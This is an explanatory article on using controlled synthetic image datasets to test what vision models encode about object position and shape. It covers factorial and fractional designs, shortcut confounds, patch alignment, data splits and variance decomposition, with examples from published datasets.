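# Controlled synthetic images as a test of what vision models encode about object position and shape

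## What is a controlled synthetic image dataset, and why not use photographs?

A controlled synthetic image dataset is a collection of images that a computer program draws from a list of settings. One entry in the list might place a red cube 40 pixels from the left edge of a grey image, and the next might place it at 80 pixels and change nothing else. The program is called the generator, and each property it sets (horizontal position, shape, colour, size, background, number of objects) is called a factor. Researchers use these images to study vision models, which are neural networks that take images as input. Because they know the value of every factor in every image, they can test whether they can recover those values from the numbers a model computes, and how the model's output changes when a single value changes.

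Most tests of vision models use photographs instead. The standard one is ImageNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Photographs resemble the images a model will process in use, but the properties of real scenes vary together. Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026), in *MAPS*, list lighting, pose, background and object category among the properties that natural images entangle. A high score on such images doesn't show which of these properties produced it.

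### Models, representations and probes

The convolutional network is the oldest of the model types that researchers test this way. Its first layer slides a small grid of weights across the image and produces a map of how well the pixels at each location match the grid. *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting* (LeCun, Huang and Bottou, 2004) describes one trained on pictures of toys. It computed eight such maps with grids of 5 by 5 pixels, shrank each map fourfold in height and width, and repeated the procedure on the shrunken maps. The network had only 90,575 weights, which is tiny by present standards, but convolutional networks still use the same principle. The same weights are applied at every location, so an object that moves ten pixels produces much the same pattern ten pixels further along. Each round of shrinking discards some of the information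 about the object's exact position.

A vision transformer starts by cutting the image into square patches. ViT-B/16, a widely used model, uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a grid of 14 by 14, or 196 patches. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a code for the patch's place in the grid. Each layer then updates every patch's list with information from the other patches, using weights computed from the image. Distant parts of the image can influence one another in the first layer, whereas a convolutional network combines them only after reducing the resolution several times.

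A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text and answers in text. Engineers usually build one by joining an image model, called the vision encoder, to a language model. The language model receives the image only through the encoder's output, so a VLM's wrong answer about a picture may come from either the encoder or the language model. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares many pairings of encoders and language models. With the same language model, one type of encoder scored 24.6 on a document test when its input was 384 pixels square and 15.9 when it was 256 pixels square.

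At each layer, these models compute a list of numbers from the image, called its representation or features. A representation encodes a factor, such as the object's horizontal position, if the factor's value can be recovered from the representation on new images. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe, which predicts the position as *w·h + b*, a weighted sum of the features *h* plus a constant. They freeze the model, fit *w* and *b* on one set of images, and measure the error on another. A small error means that the features encode the position, but not that the model uses it, since a network may retain an object's position through many layers without using it to name the object.

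### Cows, camels and the ground they stand on

Suppose someone wants to know whether a model tells cows from camels by the animal's shape, and collects 50 photographs of each. Cows mostly live on pasture and camels mostly in deserts, so 45 of the cows stand on grass and 45 of the camels on sand. A rule that ignores the animal and answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand would be right for 90 of the 100 photographs. With a generator, the same person could instead make 25 images of each animal on each type of ground, and the rule would be right for only 50 of the 100.

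| Image | Photographs | Generated images | Answer of the background rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 45 | 25 | right |
| Cow on sand | 5 | 25 | wrong |
| Camel on sand | 45 | 25 | right |
| Camel on grass | 5 | 25 | wrong |
| Score of the rule | 90% | 50% | |

Shape is the target factor here, meaning the one being tested. The background is a nuisance factor, and in the photographs it is also a confound because it varies along with the animal. The background rule is a shortcut because it works only when the confound is present. The generated set has a full factorial design, meaning it contains every combination of factors equally often, so the background rule does no better than chance.

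A second rule that does go by shape, but makes a mistake on one image in ten whatever the ground, also scores 90% on the photographs. On the generated images it still scores 90%, while the background rule scores 50%. Scoring the off-habitat animals in the photographs separately could in principle distinguish the two rules, but there are only ten of them, and a cow on a beach probably differs from a cow in a meadow in other ways as well, such as the light or the distance from the camera. Separate scores are also useful for the generated set, because an overall score of 50% could come from blind guessing or from the background rule. They would identify the background rule, which gets every animal right in its usual habitat and every other one wrong.

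*Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021) gives a version of this old example in which all the camels are on sand and all the cows are on grass. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) reports a real case, in which recognition software correctly identified cows on alpine pastures but missed or misclassified cows on a beach. For one beach picture, the software returned "Water", "Beach" and "No Person", all with high confidence, but no cow.

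### From painted toys to rendered scenes

Researchers built controlled datasets from photographs before they built fully synthetic ones. LeCun and colleagues made their dataset, NORB, from 50 toys: ten each of four-legged animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars. They painted every toy the same green, put it on a turntable, and photographed it from 36 directions and 9 heights under 6 lighting conditions with 2 cameras, for a total of 194,400 photographs. Then they cut the toys out, converted them to greyscale and pasted them onto other backgrounds. The aim, according to the project's page at NYU, was to recognise objects purely from their shape, so they removed other clues one at a time. For instance, most of the aeroplanes were larger than most of the human figures, so they rescaled each toy to a common size.

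The training images showed five toys of each kind, and the test images showed the other five. A convolutional network got 6.6% of the test images wrong on plain backgrounds and 16.7% on cluttered ones with a distractor object at the edge. With one camera view instead of two, the error on the cluttered images rose to 39.9%. Because the toys came from the same collection throughout, the difference could be attributed to the surroundings, some jitter in position and size, and the loss of depth information.

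Four years later, *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?* (Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo, 2008) reported the best-known experiment in the case against uncontrolled photographs. The experiment tested a model that should have done badly, because it imitated only V1, the first stage of visual processing in the primate cortex, and had no component designed to handle objects that move, turn or change size. The model used 96 filters that respond to stripes at 16 orientations and 6 degrees of fineness, and a linear classifier named the object from their outputs. On Caltech101, a popular benchmark of 9,144 photographs in 102 categories where guessing scores below 1%, it got 61% right after 15 training images per category and 67% after 30, which matched or beat the best published systems of the day.

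The next experiment tested whether the same vision model could tell cars from planes in images rendered from three-dimensional models. Each image had random values for five viewing parameters, covering position, scale and pose. As the permitted range of values was widened step by step, accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance for two categories. Increasing the training set from 100 to 1,530 images per category added only 2.7% at one of the middle levels of variation, so lack of training was not the reason.

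The difference between 67% on one test and 50% on the other is limited evidence, because the tests differ in nearly everything. The decline within the rendered set is stronger evidence, because the objects and the task stay the same and only the amount of variation grows. The experiment also did not identify what the model had exploited in Caltech101. Pinto and colleagues point to backgrounds that go with particular categories and to photographers who frame their subjects, and both are plausible. The criticism of benchmarks still holds, but the result is out of date as a judgment of models. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, a 2014 follow-up, returned to generated images with varying position, scale, pose and background, on which earlier models had done badly, and reported that newer models rivaled the representation in IT, a late stage of the monkey's visual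 system.

Fully synthetic sets became common in the following decade. dSprites (2017) consists of simple flat shapes. CLEVR, by Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016), has 100,000 rendered scenes of three to ten objects each. Every object is a cube, sphere or cylinder in one of two sizes, two materials and eight colours. The generator stores a complete description of each scene, including each object's position on the ground. The team used these descriptions to produce almost a million questions and their answers. One question is about the size of the cylinder to the left of a certain brown object.

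They worried that systems for answering questions about photographs had learned to guess from the wording. For example, if people mostly ask what covers the ground when there is snow on it, a system can answer "snow" without using the image and usually be right. So they balanced the answers for each type of question and checked the result with a program that received the question but no image. It scored about 50% on size and on material, which have two options each, 33% on shape, which has three, and 12.5% on colour, which has eight. These are the scores expected from guessing. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) describes a variant of the dataset in which a model is trained on some pairings of colour and shape and tested on others.

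Since then, these datasets have mainly become more realistic. PUG, from 2023, used a video-game engine to render 724 objects from 151 ImageNet classes. MAPS, by Galella and colleagues, has 2,618 photorealistic objects from 560 classes and lets the user set nine factors: four for the camera, three for the light, and the hue and saturation of the background.

### What control buys, and at what price

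The main advantage of synthetic images, as the cow and camel table shows, is that a generator can set each factor independently, so no factor predicts another unless the designer wants it to. But the designer has to choose which factors to vary, and a test cannot measure the effect of something that never changes. MAPS, for example, currently offers no control over occlusion, texture or neighbouring objects. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Five values for each of nine factors would take 1,953,125 images per object, which is why Galella and colleagues rendered a sample of 5,000 for each object they tested. A more basic objection is that grass really is evidence for cows in the world, so it is reasonable for a model to use it. A test that removes the association shows what the model relies on, but not how often it will be right on a farm.

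Synthetic images come with exact labels. Pinto and colleagues stress that this avoids the labour and errors of annotating by hand, and a human annotator would struggle to mark position to the nearest pixel anyway. But the labels are exact about the program's variables, which may not match what is visible or what people mean. Johnson and colleagues could not find a definition of "behind" that agreed with ordinary usage in every scene, so they used a geometric one based on the camera's direction. In MAPS, none of three reference models recognised five of the objects, including a bullet train, a chain and a steam locomotive, under any of the settings searched. Their labels were correct, but the long thin objects covered too few pixels. One of the models recognised all five once the camera moved closer.

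A generator can also produce matched pairs, two images that differ in exactly one factor. If the model's answer changes between them, that factor caused the change. This is hard to do with photographs, because the light and a cow's posture change while the cow walks from grass to sand. But a single matched pair doesn't show whether the effect would be the same with everything else set differently. Galella and colleagues rendered a strawberry under many combinations of background hue and camera direction. The confidence of two networks, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet, rose and fell in clearly different patterns, although the two have about the same accuracy on ImageNet. One pair from that grid would have been misleading about either network, so measuring a factor's effect takes many pairs under many settings.

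Rendering more images takes little effort and makes accuracy estimates more precise. An accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points on ten images and 1.6 on a thousand. Pinto and colleagues noted that once a model performs well at one level of variation, researchers can widen the ranges and test again. But rendering more images doesn't add more objects. Half of the classes in MAPS have four objects or fewer, and 5,000 renderings of one strawberry test a model on only one strawberry. Similarly, the simplest version of NORB has 24,300 test images but only 25 test toys. Researchers are also limited to the kinds of objects for which they have three-dimensional models. MAPS covers more than 80% of ImageNet's musical instruments, furniture and vehicles, but only about 13% of its mammals, largely because it keeps only 5 of ImageNet's 118 dog breeds.

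The last advantage has grown with the size of training sets. The image model in *Perception Encoder* (2025) trained on 5.4 billion publicly available images with their captions, and with collections that large it is hard to be sure that a given test photograph was not included. A researcher who renders new images from random settings knows that an existing model has not trained on them. This protection ends when the images are published. CLEVR's images have been free to download for years, so a careful researcher renders new ones, but then two research groups test on different images unless they share their settings. A model may also be familiar with the style of the images even if the images themselves are new. Johnson and colleagues warn that a system with hand-written knowledge of the CLEVR world could score well and be useless outside it, and they ask researchers to use CLEVR only alongside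 other tests.

Behind all of these stands the domain gap, the difference between generated images and photographs that may change how a model behaves.

### ObjectNet: control with a camera

One way to avoid the domain gap is to control how real photographs are taken. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) hired people online to photograph objects in their own homes, following randomly generated instructions. A worker might have to carry a chair into the bathroom, tip it to an angle shown in an animation on their phone, and photograph it from above. The instructions varied across four rooms, three viewpoints and 50 rotations. The dataset covers 313 classes of household object, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet.

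Six well-known networks, all trained on ImageNet, scored 40 to 45 points lower in accuracy on this dataset's pictures of the 113 shared classes than on ImageNet's own. Accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by about 15 points for the room, 20 for the rotation and 15 for the viewpoint. Most of the loss disappeared when only the favourable settings were kept. This is good evidence that ordinary photographs had inflated the networks' accuracy by showing objects the right way up and in their usual places.

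Collecting the photographs for ObjectNet was expensive. Nearly 6,000 workers submitted 95,824 images, and about 48% were discarded. Many workers who did not own the object had photographed a picture of it on a screen. At the reported 1.5 minutes per object and 10 dollars an hour, the wages come to about 24,000 dollars. The photographs are also less tightly controlled than generated images. Workers matched the requested rotation only to within about 20 degrees, some objects are easier to tip over than others, and some classes tend to come in particular colours. Four rooms, three viewpoints and 50 rotations make 600 combinations, but the average class has only about 160 images, so most combinations are missing for any given object and matched pairs are not possible.

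Borji then found that background clutter, meaning texture, edges or irrelevant objects around the object under test, confounded the comparison. ImageNet photographs often show a single object close up, whereas ObjectNet's show rooms with other things in them. Borji drew boxes around the objects in 18,574 ObjectNet images and ran networks on only the contents of the boxes. This recovered 10 to 15 points of the loss that Barbu and colleagues had reported, and 20 to 30 points when Borji ran both conditions with the same code. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. Clutter, which was neither controlled nor recorded in ObjectNet, therefore caused a fair share of the drop, but a considerable gap remained.

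The size of that gap is out of date. ResNet-152, one of the original six networks, scored 29% on the shared classes. The largest model in *Perception Encoder* scores 88.2% on those classes and 79.0% on all 313, with no training on either benchmark's labels. It scores 85.4% on ImageNet, but that test covers 1,000 classes, so the scores can't be subtracted to measure the gap. Smaller models still do worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. In *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026), a small version of CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with captions, scores 64.4% on ImageNet and 54.7% on ObjectNet. Further training on 12 million captioned images, with three different objectives, raised the ImageNet score to between 65.3% and 66.6% but lowered the ObjectNet score to between 51.0% and 51.6%, a decline that testing on ImageNet alone would have missed.

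## How are the images designed and generated?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's features encode an object's shape regardless of its colour, position and background. In a small design, each image could show one circle, square or triangle in one of four colours, at one of nine positions in a three-by-three grid, on a plain or textured background. Rendering every combination once produces 3 × 4 × 9 × 2 = 216 images. Shape is the target factor, and colour, position and background are nuisance factors. The same images could be used to study position, with position as the target factor and shape as a nuisance factor.

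*dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) follows the same plan on a much larger scale. Its images, 64 pixels square, show a white square, ellipse or heart in 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Each combination occurs once, which makes 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. The set was meant to test whether models that learn without labels recover the factors as separate quantities. Colour is listed as a factor, but its only value is white, so the images can't show whether a model responds to colour. dSprites covers 1,024 positions, compared with nine in the set of 216 images, but unlike that set it doesn't vary colour or background.

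### Factors and their values

The research question determines the target factor, but choosing the nuisance factors takes more thought. If every object in the small design were red, colour could not be a confound, but the result would hold only for red objects. Varying colour makes the result more general but multiplies the number of images. Adding the four colours and two backgrounds to dSprites would increase it to 5,898,240 images.

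The spacing of the values limits what a test can detect. If objects appear in only three columns, a model that encodes just left, middle and right scores as well as one that encodes the exact pixel. Matthey and colleagues chose the smallest steps that still changed the picture, which makes their images suitable for testing fine position.

Changing one property of an image can also change another, even when the property is as simple as colour. In *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, Chung and Kim (2026) tested 26 vision encoders on pictures of two plain shapes side by side. The shapes come in six colours on a grey background whose red, green and blue values are all 200 out of 255. By a common formula for brightness (0.299 times red, plus 0.587 times green, plus 0.114 times blue), the background has a brightness of 200, the yellow shapes 202 and the blue shapes 78. In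 greyscale, a yellow shape would almost vanish into the background. Changing a shape's colour therefore also changes its contrast, and a model that misses yellow squares may have trouble with faint edges rather than with yellow.

Orientation has a different problem, because a square looks the same after every quarter turn. If the labels 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees all belong to one picture, no model can recover which one the generator used. The best single guess under squared error is 135 degrees, and its root-mean-square error is 101 degrees. An ellipse repeats every 180 degrees, while a heart needs the full 360. In dSprites, the 40 orientations run from 0 to 2π. If they are evenly spaced and include both ends, the step is about 9.2 degrees. Quarter turns of the square then fall between the listed values, but the first and last orientations are the same for every shape. The remedy for squares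 is to label their orientation only up to a quarter turn, or to leave them out of the orientation test.

### Which combinations to render

A full factorial design, such as the one behind the 216 images, provides matched pairs without requiring extra images. Each image has 14 partners that differ from it in exactly one factor (2 other shapes, 3 colours, 8 positions and 1 background), which makes 1,512 pairs in all.

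Random sampling draws each factor independently for every image. It works for any number of factors, including continuous ones, and the researcher can stop at any number of images. But it covers the combinations unevenly. For example, 216 random draws from the 216 combinations would produce only about 137 of them, some several times. Factors also correlate by accident, typically by about 0.1 in 100 images and 0.01 in 10,000, so this matters mainly for small sets. Matched pairs are rare unless the program renders a second version of each image.

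Latin hypercube sampling spreads a small number of images more evenly over continuous factors than random sampling does. For 100 images, the program divides the range of each factor into 100 equal strips and uses each strip once, in an order shuffled separately for each factor. Purely random draws would leave about 37 of a factor's strips empty. However, the method guarantees even coverage only for each factor separately. A valid Latin hypercube could still pair the leftmost positions with the smallest objects and the rightmost with the largest, so researchers need to check the correlations between factors and reshuffle if any is high.

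A fractional factorial design renders only a chosen part of the full design, which risks confounding. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) gives a chemical example in which every run at 250 degrees uses 1.0% of a catalyst and every run at 200 degrees uses 1.5%, so a difference in yield could be due to either the temperature or the catalyst. Useful fractional designs avoid confounding single factors with each other by confounding them with interactions instead. An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on the value of another.

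Testing every combination of five factors with two levels each would need 32 images, but the design below has eight. A is shape (− circle, + square), B is background (− plain, + textured), C is colour (− red, + blue), D is position (− left, + right) and E is size (− small, + large). The first three columns contain every combination of A, B and C. The sign for D is the product of the signs for A and B, and the sign for E is the product of the signs for A and C. The last column shows the results for a model that ignores the object and answers "circle" for a plain background and "square" for a textured one.

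| Image | A | B | C | D = AB | E = AC | Background rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | + | + | right |
| 2 | + | − | − | − | − | wrong |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | + | wrong |
| 4 | + | + | − | + | − | right |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | − | right |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | + | wrong |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − | wrong |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + | right |

The model gets all four objects on the right correct and all four on the left wrong. Its accuracy is 50% for circles and for squares, and 50% for each background, colour and size. Position has no influence on the model's answers, but anyone who looked at one factor at a time would conclude that it recognises shapes only on the right. The effect of D and the interaction of A and B have the same column of signs, so these eight images can't separate the two effects, which statisticians call aliases.

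The other four factors have the same problem. A is aliased with BD and CE, B with AD, C with AE, and E with AC. The textbook appendix *Tables of 2^(k-p) Fractional Factorial Designs* lists no clear effects for this design and gives it resolution III. MathWorks' *Fractional Factorial Designs* explains that a resolution III design separates main effects (the effects of single factors) from one another but may confound them with two-factor interactions, while a resolution IV design also separates them from those interactions.

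*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) proposes fractional designs for finding the factors behind a vision model's errors. A resolution IV design needs eight images for four factors, with D = ABC, and sixteen for five. With E = ABCD, each main effect in the sixteen-image design shares its column only with the interaction of the other four factors. The paper's example of resolution IV, five factors in eight images, is therefore incorrect.

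The usual defence of fractional designs is that a few single factors and low-order interactions, such as those between two factors, account for most of the results. ReliaWiki's *Two Level Fractional Factorial Designs* calls this the sparsity of effects principle and describes such designs as a tool for early screening, when there are many factors to investigate. The principle doesn't justify the eight-image design, which confounds single factors with two-factor interactions. A background shortcut is a two-factor interaction, because the rule in the table, like the one about cows and grass, succeeds or fails depending on the combination of object and background. Since rendering takes little time or computation, a researcher with five two-level factors should normally render all 32 combinations. Fractions make more sense when there are many factors or when each image takes a lot of time or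 computation to test, and even then the suspected shortcut should have its own column.

### Placing and drawing the objects

Even when the factor values are balanced, the images can be unbalanced, because the result also depends on how the drawing code converts each value into pixels.

One such rule keeps objects inside the frame. On a canvas 224 pixels wide, an object that extends 37 pixels to each side of its centre can have its centre anywhere from 37 to 187. For a smaller object that extends 15 pixels, the range is 15 to 209. If the program picks any permitted position at random, about 40% of the small objects end up where no large object can be, so an object's position partly predicts its size. The simplest fix is to give every object the range of the largest one. Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains*, get the same result by placing objects of both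 sizes in the same 9 by 9 grid of cells. When they add irrelevant objects, they put them in random cells that don't overlap. This prevents objects from hiding one another but makes their positions slightly dependent, since no two can occupy the same cell.

Size can mean different things for different shapes. Chung and Kim's generator uses a single size setting of 37 pixels, which is the radius of a circle but half the width of a square. The circle covers π × 37², or about 4,301 pixels, and the square covers 74 × 74 = 5,476, which is 27% more. A linear probe could do well at telling the two apart by coloured area alone.

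If the programmer shrinks the square until its area matches the circle's, its sides are about 65.6 pixels long and its perimeter is about 262 pixels, compared with 232 for the circle. An equilateral triangle of the same area has a perimeter of about 299. A model that responds to the total length of edges could still separate all three without detecting corners or curves. Matching the areas always leaves the perimeters different, because a circle has the shortest perimeter of any shape with its area. The programmer can instead draw each shape in many sizes, with overlapping ranges, so that neither area nor perimeter alone identifies the shape. The ratio of squared perimeter to area would still identify it (12.6 for circles, 16 for squares, 20.8 for equilateral triangles), but that ratio doesn't change with size and can reasonably be counted as part of shape.

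Sarkar, who also planted biases in dSprites to see whether the method would find them, deliberately built a generator with this kind of leak. Its "style" setting was supposed to change only how an object was drawn, but the rough style also made objects 30% larger and the sketchy style made them 21% smaller. The test statistic, F, compares how much a model's error differs between the levels of a factor with how much it varies within them. Switching from a clean generator to the leaky one raised F from 2.4 to 7.1 for style and lowered it from 11.4 to 3.6 for size. This comparison revealed the leak, but researchers usually don't have a clean generator to compare with. Measuring the drawn objects is more direct. A list of average area, perimeter and brightness for each style would have exposed the problem without any model.

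### Positions and the patch grid

Vision transformers divide an image into patches, and the patch borders, which are not visible in the image, may cut two identical objects differently. If the nine positions of the running design have their centres at 48, 112 and 176 pixels in each direction, all the centres lie on patch borders for a model with 16-pixel patches. For a model with 14-pixel patches, the centres in the left column are 6 pixels past a border, those in the middle column are exactly on one, and those in the right column are 8 pixels past one. If this model does better in the middle, either the position or the way the borders cut the object could be the reason.

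*Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the alignment of small details with the encoder's patches matters. Its images are grids of coloured cells, always 512 pixels square. For each of two VLMs, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, a small convolutional probe was trained to read the colours from the frozen vision encoder. With patches of 16 pixels, a grid of 32 by 32 cells puts one cell in each patch, and both probes read every cell correctly when there were three colours. Accuracy generally fell as the cells became smaller, but it had a local peak at 48 by 48, where three cells span two patches, and it was lower at 64 by 64 than at neighbouring grid sizes that fit the patches less neatly.

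Zhang and colleagues attribute this to where the cells lie relative to patch borders. Cells well inside a patch are easiest to recover, those that touch a border are harder, and those that a border splits are hardest. At 64 by 64 every cell touches a border, whereas the neighbouring sizes have some cells well inside a patch, which raises their average. The explanation is plausible for 64 but seems incomplete for 48, where accuracy peaks even though patch borders split five of every nine cells. Part of the pattern may come from the probe, which has to translate one grid into another. The effect is probably much weaker in a test of large single objects than for cells smaller than a patch.

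Researchers can avoid this problem by moving each object a random number of pixels, over a range at least as wide as a patch, so that every nominal position occurs with every alignment. They have to calculate the alignment from the image the model receives, after any resizing and cropping. Chung and Kim enlarge their images from 224 to 256 pixels and crop the central 224, which moves a centre from pixel 48 to pixel 39 and enlarges a radius of 37 to 42. Their encoders include transformers with patches of 14, 16 and 32 pixels, so no single layout would give the same alignment in all of them. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) addresses the problem by running the same model with the patch grid at several offsets, realigning the outputs and averaging them. This makes predictions steadier, but a researcher studying the unmodified model still needs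 to vary the positions in the images.

### Flat shapes, cut-outs, rendered scenes and diffusion images

Flat shapes give the most control because the program sets every pixel, and the designer can calculate area, edge length and contrast in advance. Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025) built the main single-object set in *CIVET* from 4 shapes in 6 colours and 3 kinds of sheen. They placed each combination in all 81 cells of a 9 by 9 grid, for 5,832 scenes. They rejected CLEVR's rendered scenes for this purpose because occlusions, reflections and shadows might confound the results, and because CLEVR doesn't distribute its scenes evenly.

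Code that regenerates the images is more useful than a fixed collection, because any of the faults above may be discovered after publication. *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026) provides both code and ready-made images for 30 experiments from the psychology of vision, including illusions, partly hidden shapes and line drawings broken into dots. A user can regenerate each dataset with a different image size, background, stroke colour or number of samples. For example, someone testing a transformer that uses 14-pixel patches could generate images of a suitable size, whereas the stored 64-pixel images of dSprites would have to be enlarged.

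Cut-and-paste images place a photographed object at a chosen position. *CIVET* took one giraffe, one elephant and one zebra from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and put each in every one of the 81 cells in turn, for 243 scenes. Position is as exact as with flat shapes, and the fur and outline are real. But the photograph fixes the animal's pose and lighting, and its size and texture depend on its species. *CIVET* chose the three categories that CLIP recognised best, then picked each animal from the ten examples that CLIP matched most closely to its category. CLIP is the vision encoder of several of the models tested, so this selection probably raised their scores for naming the animals.

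In three-dimensional rendering, a program sets the camera, the lights and each object's position in space, then computes the image from that scene. The designer therefore has less direct control over the image than over the scene. Moving an object away from the camera makes it smaller in the image and usually shifts it up or down, so depth, apparent size and vertical position in the image change together unless the designer compensates.

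Martin and Wallis (2025), in *Controlled Synthetic Environments for Studying Mid-Level Vision*, generate images with Blender, a free 3D program, to study how models separate objects from their surroundings and infer depth. Their objects are "digital embryos", irregular solids that a program grows by imitating the development of an embryo. They have complex surfaces but belong to no familiar category, so a model can't rely on what it has learned about chairs or dogs. The pipeline piles them up following the "dead leaves" model, which layers random shapes over one another and reproduces some statistical properties of natural scenes. A researcher can vary one feature of the target objects, such as colour, while holding size and shape constant.

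When objects overlap, two of equal size may show very different amounts of surface. For each image, Blender also produces a depth map, the direction each surface point faces, and a mask that marks which pixels belong to which object. Researchers can use the masks to count each object's visible pixels and discard or match scenes accordingly. Martin and Wallis describe the pipeline but do not test models on it, so its usefulness for comparing models remains a proposal.

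Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step under the guidance of a text prompt or a sketch, can make near-photographic pictures of almost anything, but they offer the least control of the four methods. A prompt for a red cup on the left doesn't fix the cup's exact position, and replacing "red" with "blue" may also change the handle or the light. *CIVET* objects that such models sometimes draw something other than what the prompt asked for, which makes the label wrong. Sarkar also expects weaker separation between factors, though the experiments used only procedural generators. Diffusion images are more useful for checking whether a finding holds in realistic pictures than for measuring the effect of one factor. They need to be checked one by one or with a separate detector.

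### Splitting the images

Researchers fit a probe on some images and score it on others. If they split the 216 images at random, almost every test image has a near-copy in the training set, such as the same red square on the same background one position further left. A high score then shows that the probe can interpolate within a grid of images that the training set mostly covers.

Splitting a dataset by file order can make the test set unrepresentative. Matthey and colleagues stored the dSprites images in a fixed sequence, with vertical position changing fastest and shape slowest, so the first third of the file contains only squares and the last third only hearts. A model trained on the first 80% of the unshuffled file would be tested only on hearts.

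A stricter split holds out whole combinations of factor values. In the running design, each pairing of shape and colour occurs in 18 images. The researcher could keep red circles, green squares, blue triangles and yellow circles for the test, which leaves 144 images for training and 72 for testing. Every shape and every colour still occurs in training, so an unfamiliar shape or colour can't explain a probe's failure on red circles. The probe may have learned to recognise particular pairings, or it may have learned to treat red as evidence against a circle, because the split leaves no red circles in training. The split also leaves 36 circles in training against 54 squares and 54 triangles. With three shapes and four colours, no choice of held-out pairings keeps both factors balanced, because the number held out would have to be a multiple of both 3 and 4, and there are only 12 pairings in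 total. Repeating the test with different pairings held out at least shows whether the result depends on the choice.

The test set in *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains* has 3,888 images, covering every combination of 6 colours, 4 shapes, 2 sizes and 81 positions. The 1,620 training images show the same four shapes only in white, and the same six colours only on a plus sign. The test images therefore pair familiar colours and shapes in ways the model hasn't seen. This design works for teaching a model where an object is, because colour and shape are both balanced across the positions. It would be a poor way to teach shapes, since every coloured object in training is a plus. All 81 positions occur in training, so a good score doesn't show that a model can locate an object in a position it hasn't seen.

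That requires holding out positions. Leaving out only the bottom right cell of the three-by-three layout again tests a held-out combination, because the training images still include other cells in the bottom row and right column. Leaving out the whole right column is a harder test, because the probe then has to extend its rule beyond the horizontal positions it was fitted on.

Biscione and colleagues hold out an arrangement of elements from the training images, rather than a value. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, the surrounding circles change how large a central circle looks to people. Their toolbox also provides images with the same elements scrambled. Researchers can train a decoder to estimate the central circle's size from the scrambled images and then apply it to the illusion, so the decoder cannot have learned to correct for the surrounding circles.

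## How do researchers read from the images what a model encodes?

Researchers run each image through the model and store the features from one or more layers, along with the model's output. The method of analysis then depends on what they want to know: how much of the variation in the features comes from an object's position, whether a simple formula can recover the position from the features, how strongly the position affects the output, or which numbers inside the model carry information about the position to the output.

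### Splitting the variance of the features

Variance decomposition measures how much each factor contributes to the variation in the features. Take a set of images with two factors, the position *p* of a rectangle and its aspect ratio *a* (width divided by height). Let *h(p, a)* be the features for one image and *m* their average over all images. The features then split into

*h(p, a) = m + u(p) + v(a) + r(p, a)*

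where *u(p)* is the average over all images with position *p*, minus *m*, and *v(a)* is the same for aspect ratio. The remainder *r* is whatever these averages leave unexplained. In a full factorial design the variances add up:

*var(h) = var(u) + var(v) + var(r)*

Each variance here is summed over all the numbers in the features. Dividing the three terms by *var(h)* turns them into shares that add up to 100%.

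For example, suppose a single feature has the values 1 and 3 for a wide and a tall rectangle on the left, and 5 and 11 for the same two on the right. The overall mean is 5. The left images average 2 and the right ones 8, so *u* is −3 or +3 and has a variance of 9. The wide rectangles average 3 and the tall ones 7, so *v* is −2 or +2 and has a variance of 4. Adding *u* and *v* to the overall mean predicts 0, 4, 6 and 10, which are each off by 1, so the remainder has a variance of 1. Position's share of the total variance is 9/14, or 64%, aspect ratio's is 29%, and the remainder's is 7%. The remainder comes from an interaction, because going from wide to tall raises the feature by 2 on the left but by 6 on the right.

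Aubry and Russell (2015), in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, tested AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, on images of a black rectangle on a white background. They drew the rectangle at 36 positions and with 12 aspect ratios, keeping its area at about 7% of the image. The layers discussed below range from the last convolutional stage (pool5) to the last layer before the class scores (fc7).

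| AlexNet layer | Position | Aspect ratio | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool5 | 49.8% | 9.5% | 40.8% |
| fc6 | 45.1% | 22.3% | 32.6% |
| fc7 | 33.9% | 37.0% | 29.1% |

Aubry and Russell conclude that the higher layers focus more on shape and less on location. Across the layers, position goes from explaining five times as much of the variance as aspect ratio to explaining slightly less. But these are shares of a total, so position's share can fall simply because the network amplifies differences in aspect ratio. Position still accounts for a third of the variance in fc7, so that layer is far from invariant to position. The shares also depend on the range of each factor. Adding more positions between the existing ones would make little difference, but confining the rectangle to the middle of the image would probably lower position's share at every layer.

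Their experiments on colour show how much the choice of images matters. They compared AlexNet with Places, a network of the same design that learned to classify scenes, and with a network from Oxford's VGG group. One experiment used images of a square on a background of a different colour. The other two used rendered 3D models of chairs, cars, sofas, toilets and beds. In these, they varied the 3D model, which they call style, together with either the object's colour or the background's. All the shares are for fc7.

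| Network | Square: its colour | Square: background | Rendered object: its colour | Rendered object: background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 13.4% | 51.1% | 34.9% | 35.1% |
| AlexNet | 19.2% | 39.9% | 24.0% | 14.4% |
| VGG | 20.2% | 36.9% | 25.0% | 14.3% |

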